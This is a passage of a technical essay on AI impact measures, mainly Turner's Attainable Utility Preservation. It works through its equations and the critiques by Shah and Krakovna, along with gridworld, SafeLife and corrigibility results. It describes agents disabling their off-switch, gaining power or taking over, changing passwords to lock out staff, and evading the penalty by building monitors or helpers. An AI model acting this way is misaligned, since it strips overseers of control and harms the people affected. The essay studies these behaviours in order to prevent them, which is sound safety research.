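In the hospital, the penalty is now 0.041λ for a day of treatment in L, and 0.111λ for the day of research and for each day of treatment in H. Over the whole future, researching and then treating patients is worth 9 − 1.111λ, and treating patients in L forever is worth 3.33 − 0.412λ. Both totals reach zero at λ = 8.1, so the agent does the research if λ is below 8.1 and does nothing if λ is above it. No value of λ makes it skip the research and treat patients with the methods it has. Changing the third of a point it earns for a day of treatment in L wouldn't help, as long as research remained the best plan, because the two totals would still reach zero together.

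Turner noticed part of the trouble. Q* includes the reward that an action brings immediately, so under equation 2 the agent pays for all the extra reward it earns, whether or not it gains any power. His next version compares only the positions in which the action and inaction leave the agent. If s′ is the state that follows action a, and s″ the state that follows inaction, it reads:

Equation 3: R(s,a) − λ |E[V*(s′)] − E[V*(s″)]| / Q*(s,∅)

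Treating patients now incurs no penalty in either state, because it leaves the hospital no better placed the next morning than if the agent had done nothing. Research incurs a penalty of 0.123λ. The agent does the research if λ is below 45.9. Above that, it treats patients in L without researching, which is what Turner wanted. But Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the exemption is safe only if greedy pursuit of R is safe, since an agent is not penalised for reward it can seize in a single step.

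Turner's next concern was the denominator. Q*(s,∅) grows as an agent becomes more powerful, so under equation 3 the same gain costs a powerful agent less than a weak one. Turner thought it should be the other way round. He guessed that an agent could go from 50 to 90 per cent of the most it could possibly attain by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, whereas going from 90 to 99 per cent would probably involve taking power away from people. He also noted that even locking a superintelligent system in a box barely lowers the best it could do, so the changes in V* might always look small. He therefore divided by what the agent would lose if it did nothing for one step and then acted as well as possible:

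Equation 4: R(s,a) − λ |E[V*(s′)] − E[V*(s″)]| / (V*(s) − Q*(s,∅))

If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is already the best option and the agent does nothing. In L the denominator is 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, so the penalty for research is 1.111λ, nine times what it was before, and the agent does research only if λ is below 5.1. Turner described the penalty as generally no more than λ. Here it is λ/γ, which is a little more, because research earns nothing on the day it is done. The new denominator stops the penalty from fading as the agent becomes more patient. With γ = 0.99 the penalty is still 1.01λ. But the benefit of research grows with patience, so λ would then have to exceed about 65 to deter the agent from doing it.

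One reader of the series found a way to exploit this denominator, since the penalty for an action now depends on how good the best available action is. Suppose no action gives an immediate reward. With γ = 0.9, an action that raises V* by 1 incurs a penalty of 1.11λ if it is the best available, but only 0.011λ if the agent could instead take one that raises V* by 100. An agent might therefore arrange to make its gains when something far better is also possible. The reader imagined it giving up the chance to colonise distant galaxies to gain control of the Milky Way with little penalty. Turner answered that designers could cap the reward. He expected a safe range of penalty weights to remain, but agreed that the equation needed checking for odd incentives. He also admitted that he had arrived at the denominator by thinking about which scaling would keep making sense, whereas he thought the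 other changes followed from the idea itself.

His last change was to penalise only increases:

Equation 5: R(s,a) − λ max(E[V*(s′)] − E[V*(s″)], 0) / (V*(s) − Q*(s,∅))

An agent has no reason to throw away its ability to pursue its own goal, but many harmless plans reduce that ability a little. If the hospital has only one dose of a rare drug, it can do less good after giving the dose than before. Equation 4 would penalise the agent for giving the dose, and equation 5 wouldn't. The hospital's original choices involve no such losses, so both equations give the same results for them.

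| | Equation 2 | Equation 3 | Equations 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of treating in L | 0.041λ | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of research | 0.111λ | 0.123λ | 1.111λ |
| Cost of treating in H | 0.111λ | 0 | 0 |
| Agent researches if λ is below | 8.1 | 45.9 | 5.1 |
| Agent's choice above that weight | Do nothing | Treat in L | Treat in L |

Equation 5 succeeds here. Designers who start with a very heavy penalty get a hospital that treats its patients, and they can leave the penalty there. But this depends on the poor methods being worth something. Suppose treatment in L cures nobody and earns nothing, as in a laboratory looking for a first cure. Research is still worth 9 − 1.111λ, and the only alternative is worth zero. The agent does the research if λ is below 8.1 and otherwise does nothing, as it did under equation 2.

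### A ceiling on the penalised agent

An agent under equation 5 doesn't maximise R. It maximises R minus the penalty, which we can call R_AUP. Turner considered the worry that such an agent might become much more able to pursue R_AUP while somehow keeping its measured ability to pursue R unchanged. His answer was a bound. The penalty is never negative, so no plan can earn more R_AUP than R, and in every state

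V*(s) for R ≥ V*(s) for R_AUP.

Turner concluded that designers could keep the agent from becoming more able to pursue its actual objective, R_AUP, by limiting its ability to pursue R, which they know how to write down.

The bound is correct, but it only caps the value the agent can reach, and that value can still rise a long way before it hits the cap. Take the hospital under equation 5 with λ = 5. In L, the best the agent can do after the penalty is subtracted is 9 − 5.56 = 3.44. In H it is 10. Doing the research therefore nearly triples the agent's best penalised value, while V* for R rises only from 9 to 10. Turner acknowledged in a footnote that the value of R_AUP could still climb as far as the value of R, and said this didn't strike him as a big deal. This possible rise matters most for a very capable agent, because its V* is high from the start and the cap is therefore far above anything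 it is currently doing.

### The off-switch test

Turner tried equation 5 in one small grid world, Correction. The agent earns a point for reaching a green square, and it can disable the switch its designers would use to turn it off. Under the earlier version with an auxiliary goal, the agent disabled the switch and finished the level whenever λ was 1 or less. Under equation 5, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less.

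A much lighter penalty was enough to stop the agent from resisting its designers. The two thresholds arise for different reasons. Under the earlier version, the agent's main penalty came at the end, because finishing the level destroyed its ability to achieve the auxiliary goal. Finishing gained it 1 point and lost it about λ. Under equation 5, the agent is penalised for following the best route to the square, but not for finishing the level. Turner pointed this out himself. He left open whether the equation would encourage the mild plans he wanted in a richer world, and he thought that experiments could settle the question.

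### The same price for every best step

Shah examined equation 5 algebraically and found that what the agent pays along its best route has little to do with power. He assumed a predictable world in which reward depends only on the state. Suppose the best action leads to state s′ and inaction leads to state s″. Then

V*(s) = R(s) + γV*(s′)

Q*(s,∅) = R(s) + γV*(s″)

Subtracting one from the other gives the denominator of equation 5, γ[V*(s′) − V*(s″)]. The numerator is the same expression without the γ, so the bracketed difference cancels and the penalty for the best action is λ/γ.

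The cancellation is a serious problem for an equation meant to measure power. The best available action receives a penalty of λ/γ whether it is seizing the planet or putting one more paperclip in a box. Any other action receives a fraction of that penalty, depending on how much of the best possible improvement over inaction it achieves. Equation 5 therefore measures how closely the agent is following its best plan. Shah thought this was more like satisficing or quantilizing, which are ways to keep an agent from optimising too hard, than like a limit on power.

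He also drew a stronger conclusion. Adding up λ/γ for every step of an endless plan, he got an infinite penalty, and inferred that the agent could never switch to its best plan for the rest of time, whatever its task. This sum contains a slip. The penalty is part of the agent's reward, so a penalty paid in t days' time should be multiplied by γᵗ like any other reward. The total is then

λ/γ + λ + γλ + γ²λ + … = λ / (γ(1 − γ))

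which is finite. With γ = 0.9 it comes to 11.1λ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no plan can earn more than 10 in total, so the agent will refuse to follow its best plan forever if λ is above 0.9. With a lighter penalty it may well follow it. Shah's conclusion therefore holds for heavy penalties only, and even then, as he noted, only if some action is always better than doing nothing. But the flat price of λ/γ survives the correction, and it is the more damaging result.

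It may also explain the off-switch test. If each step towards the green square incurs a penalty of about λ, then at λ = 0.125 the penalty for eight steps cancels the one point the agent gets for arriving. The threshold would then depend on the distance to the square, and an agent with no off-switch to disable would receive much the same penalty for the same walk.

### Rewards for actions and rewards for states

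In the original hospital, however, the agent is penalised only once, for the research, rather than by λ/γ for every good step. It then treats patients in H without penalty because its reward comes from the act of treating them, whereas Shah assumed that reward comes from being in a state.

For a reward that depends on actions, let A be the extra reward that the best action brings today compared with inaction, and let D be the extra V* it brings tomorrow. The penalty under equation 5 is then λD/(A + γD). Research brings no extra reward today, so A is zero and the penalty is λ/γ, as in Shah's calculation. Treating patients in H brings a point today but no improvement tomorrow, so D is zero and so is the penalty. If reward depends only on the state, no action can bring extra reward today, so A is always zero and the penalty is λ/γ for every best action that improves on inaction.

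To see how much this matters, suppose the hospital earns its points for the recovered patients on its wards each morning, instead of for the previous day's treatments. The doctors, methods and patients are all the same. The points simply arrive one day later and belong to a state. Starting from L with empty wards, the agent's plans under equation 5 are worth:

| Plan | Points for treatments | Points for recoveries |
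|---|---|---|
| Research, then treat | 9 − 1.11λ | 8.1 − 11.11λ |
| Treat in L without researching | 3.33 | 3 − 4.12λ |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

When the agent earns points for treatments, a heavy enough penalty leads it to run a modest, useful hospital. When it earns points for recoveries, the scores of both working plans reach zero at λ = 0.729. The agent does the research below that value and nothing above it, so no value of λ makes it prefer the modest plan.

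Equation 3 was meant to let an agent earn reward freely as long as it didn't gain power, but it exempts only reward for the action itself. When the reward is for reaching the next state, V*(s′) includes it, so the equation counts a recovered patient as a gain in ability. Turner wrote his equations with rewards for actions, and Shah chose rewards for states to simplify the algebra, so neither misread the other. An ordinary reward-maximiser would do the research either way. Under equation 5, this choice, which designers might make for convenience, determines whether the agent ever treats patients with the methods it has.

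### Removing the denominator

Shah suspected that the odd result came from the denominator, which he called mostly a hack based on intuition. So he tried the penalty without it, in a world where inaction changes nothing. The penalty on each step is then λ[V*(s′) − V*(s)] if the agent's action is no worse than inaction.

Over a whole plan, most of this cancels. The V* of each state along the way appears twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves. On arrival the agent pays λV* for that state, and one step later it gets the same amount back. The refund is worth slightly less because it comes later. For the state the agent reaches on day t, the difference is

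λ(γᵗ⁻¹ − γᵗ)V*(sₜ) = γᵗ × [λ(1 − γ)/γ] × V*(sₜ)

The penalty therefore has the same effect as a daily deduction for being in a good state, equal to λ(1 − γ)/γ times the state's V*. Shah gave the constant as λ(1 − γ), omitting the division by γ, but this doesn't affect his argument. In the hospital example the constant is λ/9, so the agent loses λ for each day it begins in L and 1.11λ for each day it begins in H.

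Shah objected that this penalises the agent for reaching good states in proportion to how good they are. Turner could fairly reply that V* is his measure of ability, so a penalty in proportion to V* is more or less what he asked for. But V* is also high when an agent has nearly finished an ordinary job. The courier with a single parcel has a higher V* at the customer's door than at home, so she would be penalised for getting there. Without the denominator, the penalty does at least depend on the size of the gain, so seizing the planet is penalised more than boxing a paperclip. But the same rise in V* still brings the same penalty, whether the agent has acquired new means or made progress with the old ones.

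A small further change would make the penalty useless. Reinforcement learning researchers often give an agent extra rewards during training to guide it towards its goal, which is called *reward shaping*. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment where this went wrong. Researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so the agent rode in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

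Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designers give every state a number, Φ(s), called its *potential*, and for each move from s to s′ they add to the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that rides in a circle now loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Over any complete plan, the extra rewards cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. Every plan from the same start gets this same bonus, so the best plan doesn't change. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of addition may change which plan is best unless the designers know more about the environment.

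If the potential is −λV*, the extra reward is −λ[γV*(s′) − V*(s)]. This is the penalty without the denominator, except that it discounts the next state's V* and rewards losses in V*. In the hospital, it adds 9λ to the value of each option. Researching and then treating goes from 9 to 9 + 9λ, treating without researching from 3.33 to 3.33 + 9λ, and doing nothing from 0 to 9λ. The agent therefore does the research however large λ is, even though this looks like a reasonable way to penalise gains in ability, and arguably a more careful one than Turner's.

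The discounted version still fails if it penalises only increases. V*(s) is at least today's reward plus γV*(s′), so if rewards are never negative, γV*(s′) can't be larger than V*(s). The discounted change is therefore never an increase, and the penalty is always zero. This is Shah's argument from perfect foresight, restated in terms of a penalty. Without the denominator, Turner's penalty deters the agent only because it doesn't discount tomorrow's V*, and a single factor of γ seems a poor way to distinguish using power from gaining it.

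### Nothing or everything

Krakovna reached a similar verdict by intuition, without working through the algebra. She thought that defining the penalty by the agent's own goal set the task and the penalty directly against each other. She expected an agent under these equations either to do nothing or to maximise its reward, depending on the weight, and to be useless in both cases.

In the hospital example, her objection holds for equation 2. It also holds for equation 5 if the points are for recoveries or if nothing useful can happen before the research, but not if a day's work with existing methods earns points by itself. Her objection is therefore strongest for long projects whose reward comes at the end, which include many of the things people would want a very capable agent to do.

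Other readers objected more directly to the treatment of long plans. One asked how an agent under equations 3 to 5 could ever be superhuman. Suppose it earns reward for making paperclips, but all it can do in the next moment is move its arm towards the wire. That movement earns no reward and is penalised for making the agent better able to earn reward later, so the agent might prefer to stay still. The designers could reward the movement too, but they would need to know in advance which steps were useful. They couldn't know this for a new machine they hadn't thought of, and the reader suspected that the agent would end up doing whatever a person would have thought best. Another reader described an agent that forever repeats an action worth one point, when a few unrewarded steps that acquire hardly any resources would lead to something much better.

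Turner replied that an agent under his equations maximises its total over time rather than being simply greedy, so it may accept an unrewarded step for the sake of a later reward. The hospital agent does this when λ is low. But he agreed with the main criticism, that equation 5 "penalizes the agent for moving towards its objective." He illustrated what he had intended with a walker who starts 1,050 feet above sea level and may go anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. The agent should be free to use roughly the resources it has, but should be penalised heavily for acquiring more. He accepted that the equations didn't fully capture this.

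In the same exchange he said he had come to think over the previous year that penalising gains in the agent's own goal was worse than penalising average gains across other goals. He had favoured the opposite view for superhuman agents at the end of the series. Even when he first published equation 5, he hadn't presented it as finished. He told one reader that it might work but that nobody should put it in a highly capable AI system. He also listed an unsolved problem in which the agent restricts its own future actions so that the penalty disappears.

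Krakovna also objected that equation 5 ignores losses and considers only the agent's own goal, problems that fixing the algebra wouldn't solve. Together they leave the agent no reason to avoid damaging things that its goal doesn't mention. In her example of the virus laboratory, the agent would be penalised for reading biology textbooks but not for causing a pandemic. Turner replied that he had designed the equations for superintelligent agents, which he expected to cause catastrophe mainly by gaining power. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent system will avoid breaking vases as long as people still have power over it, because breaking them would get it into trouble.

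This answer relies on the equations keeping the agent's power low, which Shah doubted. As he saw it, preventing a catastrophe means protecting people's ability to get what they want, while the penalty restrains the agent's ability to get what it wants. The agent's goal differs from people's goals, or nobody would need the penalty. So there has to be some reason why restraining the agent's ability would protect people's, and the obvious candidate is that the agent's general power affects both. Shah didn't believe that penalising gains in R would keep that power low unless the penalty was so heavy that the agent did nothing.

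There is little experimental evidence either way. Krakovna complained that nobody had validated the own-goal penalty experimentally. Turner replied that it would be fairer to say nobody had validated it thoroughly, since he had run the off-switch test. At a reviewer's suggestion, he and his co-authors also tried basing the penalty on the agent's own reward in SafeLife, a large grid game in which an agent can wreck fragile green patterns while doing its task. The agent earned about as much reward and did about as much damage as one with no penalty. Changes in its ability to earn reward were unrelated to the damage it did, because its reward didn't depend on the green patterns. The published paper omits this trial.

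Krakovna had expected the own-goal penalty to do badly in SafeLife. Turner agreed that it would, but said the environment was irrelevant to his claim because the agent there has nobody to take power from. The trial also used the formula from the SafeLife paper, which is closer to equation 2 than to equation 5, so the result is only weak evidence against equation 5.

Krakovna proposed a better test, in which the agent can put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. The designers would vary λ to see whether the agent ever chose the modest plan, or just switched from taking over to doing nothing. Nobody appears to have published such a test for equation 5, or a repaired version of the equation.

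## Measuring ability by other goals

The problem with the own-goal equations was that an agent's V* for its own goal rises whenever it gets nearer to finishing its job. Designers can avoid this by measuring ability with goals that the agent isn't pursuing. A courier who walks to her customer's door becomes more able to deliver that parcel, but hardly more able to grow vegetables or see her friends. If she takes over the town, she becomes more able to do nearly anything. Krakovna thought designers should limit ability in this general sense, and Shah also preferred this form of the penalty.

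Shah's reason is that attainable utility for a goal the agent isn't serving does change as the agent acts. For its own goal, an optimal agent in a predictable world expects the same total from start to finish. For some other goal i, the total changes on day t by

γᵗ [Rᵢ + γVᵢ*(sₜ₊₁) − Vᵢ*(sₜ)]

The bracket is zero if the agent's action is also the best one for goal i, and negative otherwise. A courier who spends today mending her bicycle loses a day she could have spent gardening, even if she planned the repair long ago. So the bracket can be negative even for a perfect planner.

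### The original penalty

In the original version of AUP, the designers choose N auxiliary goals, and the agent receives

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − (λ/N) Σᵢ |Qᵢ*(s,a) − Qᵢ*(s,∅)|

For each auxiliary goal, the agent works out the best it could do after the action and the best it could do after inaction. The penalty is λ times the average size of the difference. Suppose the courier has three auxiliary goals, with these made-up values of Q*:

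| Action | See friends | Grow vegetables | Read at home | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (∅) | 60 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Deliver on foot | 60 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Learn which doorbells are broken | 60 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Repair the bicycle | 75 | 52 | 50 | 9 |
| Sell the garden | 60 | 1 | 50 | 13 |

Repairing the bicycle and then cycling is worth 180 parcels to her, and walking forever is worth 100, so she keeps delivering on foot if λ is above about 8.9. She can also learn about the doorbells without penalty, although this makes her better at her job and Turner's instruction, taken literally, would forbid it.

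The penalty uses the absolute value of the difference, so gains and losses both count. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early statement of the method, explains that some actions use up opportunities and so shrink what an agent can attain, while others, such as gathering resources, enlarge it. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) justify penalising gains with the example of an agent whose designers are about to switch it off. If it does nothing, it will be switched off and unable to achieve anything. If it hides in the factory, it stays far more able to pursue every auxiliary goal. Hiding therefore counts as a gain, which a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage.

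Their aim was also broader than limiting power. They pictured designers who give an agent a faulty reward function, watch what it does, and then correct the function. The correction comes too late if the agent has already wrecked expensive machinery. So the agent should stay able to pursue the correct goal, even though nobody has written that goal down yet.

### Why random goals can serve

In the first experiments, a computer generated the auxiliary goals at random, so they carried no information about what people wanted. They could still be useful because different goals often depend on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean factory floor, and breaking a machine prevents an agent from using it to make any product. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a random sample of goals will therefore tend to preserve its ability to pursue the correct one.

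In one of the small worlds that Turner and colleagues tested, five random goals were enough to avoid side effects. If abilities at different goals were unrelated, designers would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

The penalty also depends on how easily the agent can undo what it did. In their later work on SafeLife, Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its attainable utility for any goal differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this bound is 1 for an action that the agent can undo in one step and about 5.2 for one that takes seven steps to undo. For an irreversible action, the difference can be nearly 10. The courier can walk back, so walking towards her customer incurs a fairly small penalty.

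### Reachable states and future tasks

Two related methods look much the same but treat gains in ability differently. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured which states of the world an agent can still get to. They defined the reachability of a state as 1 discounted by the number of steps the agent needs to reach it, so a state three steps away has a reachability of γ³. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline in which the agent did nothing:

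(1/|S|) Σₛ max(Reach(baseline → s) − Reach(now → s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states. Earlier methods only checked whether the agent could return to where it started. An agent that had broken one of a hundred vases couldn't return, so it had no further reason to spare the rest. Under relative reachability, every extra broken vase puts more states out of reach and increases the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues note that AUP becomes almost the same measure if designers give it one auxiliary goal for each state.

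But the "max" in the formula drops all gains in reachability from the penalty. An agent that took over the planet would incur no penalty for being able to reach more states than before. Relative reachability in this form prevents damage but doesn't limit ability, although designers could penalize gains too by replacing the "max" with an absolute difference.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes the future-task method, which is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. The agent earns extra reward for being able to complete a randomly chosen later task, such as putting flowers in a vase it has just walked past. The simplest form of the method rewards the agent for becoming more able, which is the opposite of what Turner wanted. In a test world with a sushi restaurant,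 the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because it might need the dish for a later task.

To stop this, Krakovna and colleagues compared the agent with an imaginary one that had done nothing from the start, and gave credit only for goals that both could reach. If a goal would be three steps away after inaction, the agent can earn at most γ³ for it, even if it buys a car and could get there in one step. If it wrecks the road and needs five steps, it earns γ⁵. In a predictable world, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, so it again has no reason to avoid gains in ability.

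In small test worlds, the exact version of this method caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. The exact version needed too much memory to run in the largest world, a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per attempt there, compared with three for an agent without this reward.

Another possible measure, *empowerment*, does not refer to goals. It is the amount of information that an agent's actions carry about what will happen next, and it is high when the agent can reliably bring about many different outcomes. Other researchers had considered keeping empowerment low, but Turner and colleagues objected that the measure depends too much on how designers describe the agent's actions. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that an agent could replace the sushi on the belt with a vase, let the vase break, and have the same empowerment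 as before.

### The gridworld experiments

In 2019, Turner and colleagues compared seven agents in five tiny worlds. In Options, the agent has to move a crate without getting it permanently stuck in a corner. In Damage, it has to avoid bumping into a person pacing back and forth. In Correction, its designers are about to switch it off, and it can disable the switch. Offset rewards the agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt and tests whether it then puts the vase back on the belt, where it will break. In Interference, it should let a pallet reach the person waiting for it.

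The AUP agents had 30 random auxiliary goals, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. Four of them, full AUP and three variants that each changed one design choice, planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world, as did the relative reachability agent. "Model-free" AUP learned by trial and error and compared each action with a single step of inaction.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
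|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, no penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP penalising losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
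| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The failure of model-free AUP in Correction confirms one of Shah's worries, that a comparison with inaction may measure only what the agent loses by waiting. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 point per step. With γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points. But if the agent can disable the switch just as well on the next step, disabling it now gains only 1 point over doing nothing. Full AUP avoids this by comparing the two choices after several further steps of inaction. By then, the designers have switched off the agent if it left the switch alone, so the comparison measures the full difference.

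Correction is the only one of the five worlds that tests whether an agent avoids gaining ability. Options and Damage test for harm, and the other two test whether the penalty itself encourages odd behaviour. The agent that passes Correction never reaches its goal, because it lets its designers switch it off first. The table also doesn't show that random goals are a better measure than reachable states. Turner and his co-authors expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains.

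### SafeLife

The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules, with billions of possible states. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The designers also want it to leave the green patterns alone, but its reward doesn't depend on them. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent, and disturbing one pattern adds about 4 points.

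Turner and colleagues let an agent wander at random and trained a small neural network to compress each screen it saw to a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number high, because random goals defined separately for every state would have been impossible to learn in such a large world. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then trained on the real task while λ rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1.

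The researchers compared the main AUP agent with agents trained by two standard methods, PPO and DQN, without any penalty. They also tested a "naive" agent, which lost reward for every cell that differed from the start of the game, and a second AUP agent, which used a cruder random goal. The main AUP agent compared with PPO as follows:

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's |
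|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

The naive agent did less damage than AUP on the second and third tasks but earned less reward. On the fourth task, where the world changes by itself, it usually wandered and earned no reward. The AUP agent with the cruder goal cut side effects by 48 per cent on the fourth task and by little or nothing on the others.

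AUP's higher reward is surprising, since a penalty should hold an agent back. Turner and his co-authors suggested that the penalty might also have guided the agent's learning. If so, some of the improvement may have little to do with preserving abilities. They were also surprised that one auxiliary goal worked well while four or eight worked badly. If random goals help because together they cover more of what matters, adding more should have helped, as it had in the small worlds. They couldn't explain why it didn't. Raising λ further made the agent more cautious until it stopped moving.

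These 2020 results are about small agents and concern damage rather than power. Overman and Bayati (2026) have since applied the idea to language models in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace the attainable utilities with scores from any set of overseers, including weaker AI models, and raise λ after each failure.

### A ranked list of objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a form of AUP as one part of a larger design. A *corrigible* agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi gives the agent five objectives in order of priority:

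1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Leave the auxiliary goals as they would have been after inaction.
5. Do the task.

The fourth objective is *belief-based* because the agent can't see the whole state of the world. It has a probability for each state it might be in, and compares what it expects after its action with what it would expect after inaction. The penalty is the average of

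|E[uᵢ after inaction] − E[uᵢ after the action]|

over the auxiliary goals, where uᵢ scores the next state between 0 and 1. Unlike Q*, this doesn't require the agent to work out an optimal plan for each goal. Designers can still include ability in the score, for example by letting uᵢ be the chance that somebody could switch the agent off within a certain number of steps.

In Nayebi's model, each objective has a weight, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that the task can never outweigh a safety objective. An optimal agent that makes a single decision will therefore wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and keep the auxiliary goals unchanged, and will do the task as well as it can within those limits. If the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the error.

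Because of the ranking, even the smallest penalty the agent can incur under the fourth objective outweighs anything it could gain from the task, whereas in ordinary AUP a useful enough result can outweigh the penalty. A cure for cancer would change many things that auxiliary goals might measure, so designers would have to choose those goals narrowly. Nayebi also offers a version that ignores changes below a fixed threshold.

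Nayebi extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and create other agents, provided that the created agents inherit the same objectives. But the theorem's conditions can hold only for a very impatient agent. The theorem requires three safety margins, each larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that includes the first four weights, where γ is the discount factor. These weights, α₁ to α₄, are in descending order, so the sum is larger than 4α₄. Since the third margin is always smaller than α₄, 8γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1, which means that γ must be below 1/9.

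An agent covered by the theorem must value a parcel tomorrow at less than a ninth of a parcel today. Such an agent is close to the short-sighted one that Shah considered useless.

Nayebi also proves that people benefit from the agent on average, but only under further assumptions. In the single-decision case, the person must switch the agent off whenever its action has a lower expected value than shutdown, and shutting it down at the start must not be harmful. With repeated decisions, the lowest expected value of the task in any safe round must also be at least B, the most that a single round can be worth. These guarantees do not cover an agent whose objectives an attacker has overwritten, and Nayebi shows that no general procedure can decide whether such an agent will ever misbehave.

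### Plans that the measured goals miss

Turner remained fairly optimistic about auxiliary goals for agents less capable than people. At the end of his 2020 series, he gave a 65 per cent chance that some version of AUP solves side effects for such agents across an extremely wide range of real tasks. He turned to the own-goal penalty because he worried about agents much cleverer than their designers.

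He used staying switched on as the auxiliary goal and considered it a fairly good stand-in for power. He thought the penalty would cover all the classic AI takeover stories if designers compared what the agent could attain a week after acting with what it could attain after a week of doing nothing. But he thought a clever enough agent could get around the penalty.

In Turner's example, an agent builds a machine that monitors the agent's behaviour. If the agent tries to stay switched on as an end in itself, the machine limits it to its original chance of survival. The agent's best possible chance of survival is unchanged, so the penalty is zero. But the agent can still gain as much power as it likes for making paperclips, because the machine doesn't interfere with that.

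Using thirty random goals instead of one wouldn't obviously help, because the machine wouldn't need to recognise each goal. It could step in whenever the agent stopped making paperclips, and limit the agent to what it could have attained before. Turner thought that the random-goal penalty and relative reachability were both open to tricks of this kind.

The courier's doorbells are a harmless example of the same gap. Learning about them made her better at her job without changing her measured abilities, which seemed to be an advantage of the method. Designers want the agent to be able to make small improvements like this, but they can't use the penalty to distinguish them from a huge improvement that happens not to change the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals.

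Measuring ability by the agent's own goal closes this gap, but the own-goal penalty has other loopholes. In one, the agent creates a helper that restrains the agent. In his exchange with Krakovna, Turner said he was slightly more optimistic about the own-goal approach for superintelligent agents.

### The virus and the textbook

In Krakovna's laboratory example, if designers switch to measuring ability by the agent's own goal, the agent is penalized for reading a biology textbook but no longer for letting a virus escape.

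With random auxiliary goals, the order should be reversed. The textbook helps with a few biology-related goals but makes little difference to the rest. A pandemic would affect the agent's ability to achieve almost anything that depends on other people, such as getting a parcel delivered or keeping the electricity on. Krakovna thought that a random set of goals would cover the outcomes people care about reasonably well, whereas the agent's own goal usually wouldn't.

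This depends on the auxiliary goals concerning things outside the laboratory. In SafeLife, the auxiliary goal was based on what the agent saw on its screen. If the virus designer sees only test tubes and its auxiliary goals concern only those, a pandemic outside may hardly affect its ability to achieve them unless it disrupts the laboratory. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect. The agent also has to foresee that the virus might escape, because a penalty on expected effects won't make it more careful about an escape it doesn't expect.

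Delayed effects are another difficulty. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will blow over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If designers compare each action with inaction from that moment on, the agent incurs a penalty for opening the door. But once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to close the door. A virus designer might leave a freezer open in the same way. Comparing the agent with one that had done nothing since the beginning would solve this, but in the gridworlds that baseline led the AUP agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

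### The agent's abilities and other people's

Shah asked why restraining an agent's pursuit of its own goal should protect people's pursuit of theirs. The case for protection is stronger when the penalty uses random goals instead of the agent's own, because an agent that becomes more able to do nearly everything has probably gained the kind of power that could threaten people. But the random-goal penalty still measures what the agent can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the futures AUP and the future-task method protect are likewise the agent's own options.

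Suppose an AI system that manages a building changes all the passwords, so the people who work there can no longer get in. The system can still open every door, so its ability to pursue any auxiliary goal may be unchanged. The change is also easy to reverse, but only for the system. A penalty based on the system's own abilities would be close to zero, unless one of the auxiliary goals depended on what those people do next.

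This problem doesn't seem to arise in SafeLife. Turner told Krakovna that people can affect a SafeLife level only through the agent, so preserving the agent's abilities preserves theirs. He said that exactly where to draw the boundary around such cases was "a great question". In the building, however, people have hands and keys of their own, so their abilities can fall while the agent's stay the same.

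Designers could measure people's abilities directly. Turner and colleagues mention a method that preserves how well another agent in the same environment can do. For the building, the designers would then need to model what the staff can do and at least roughly what they want. Random goals were attractive because they seemed to make such a model unnecessary.

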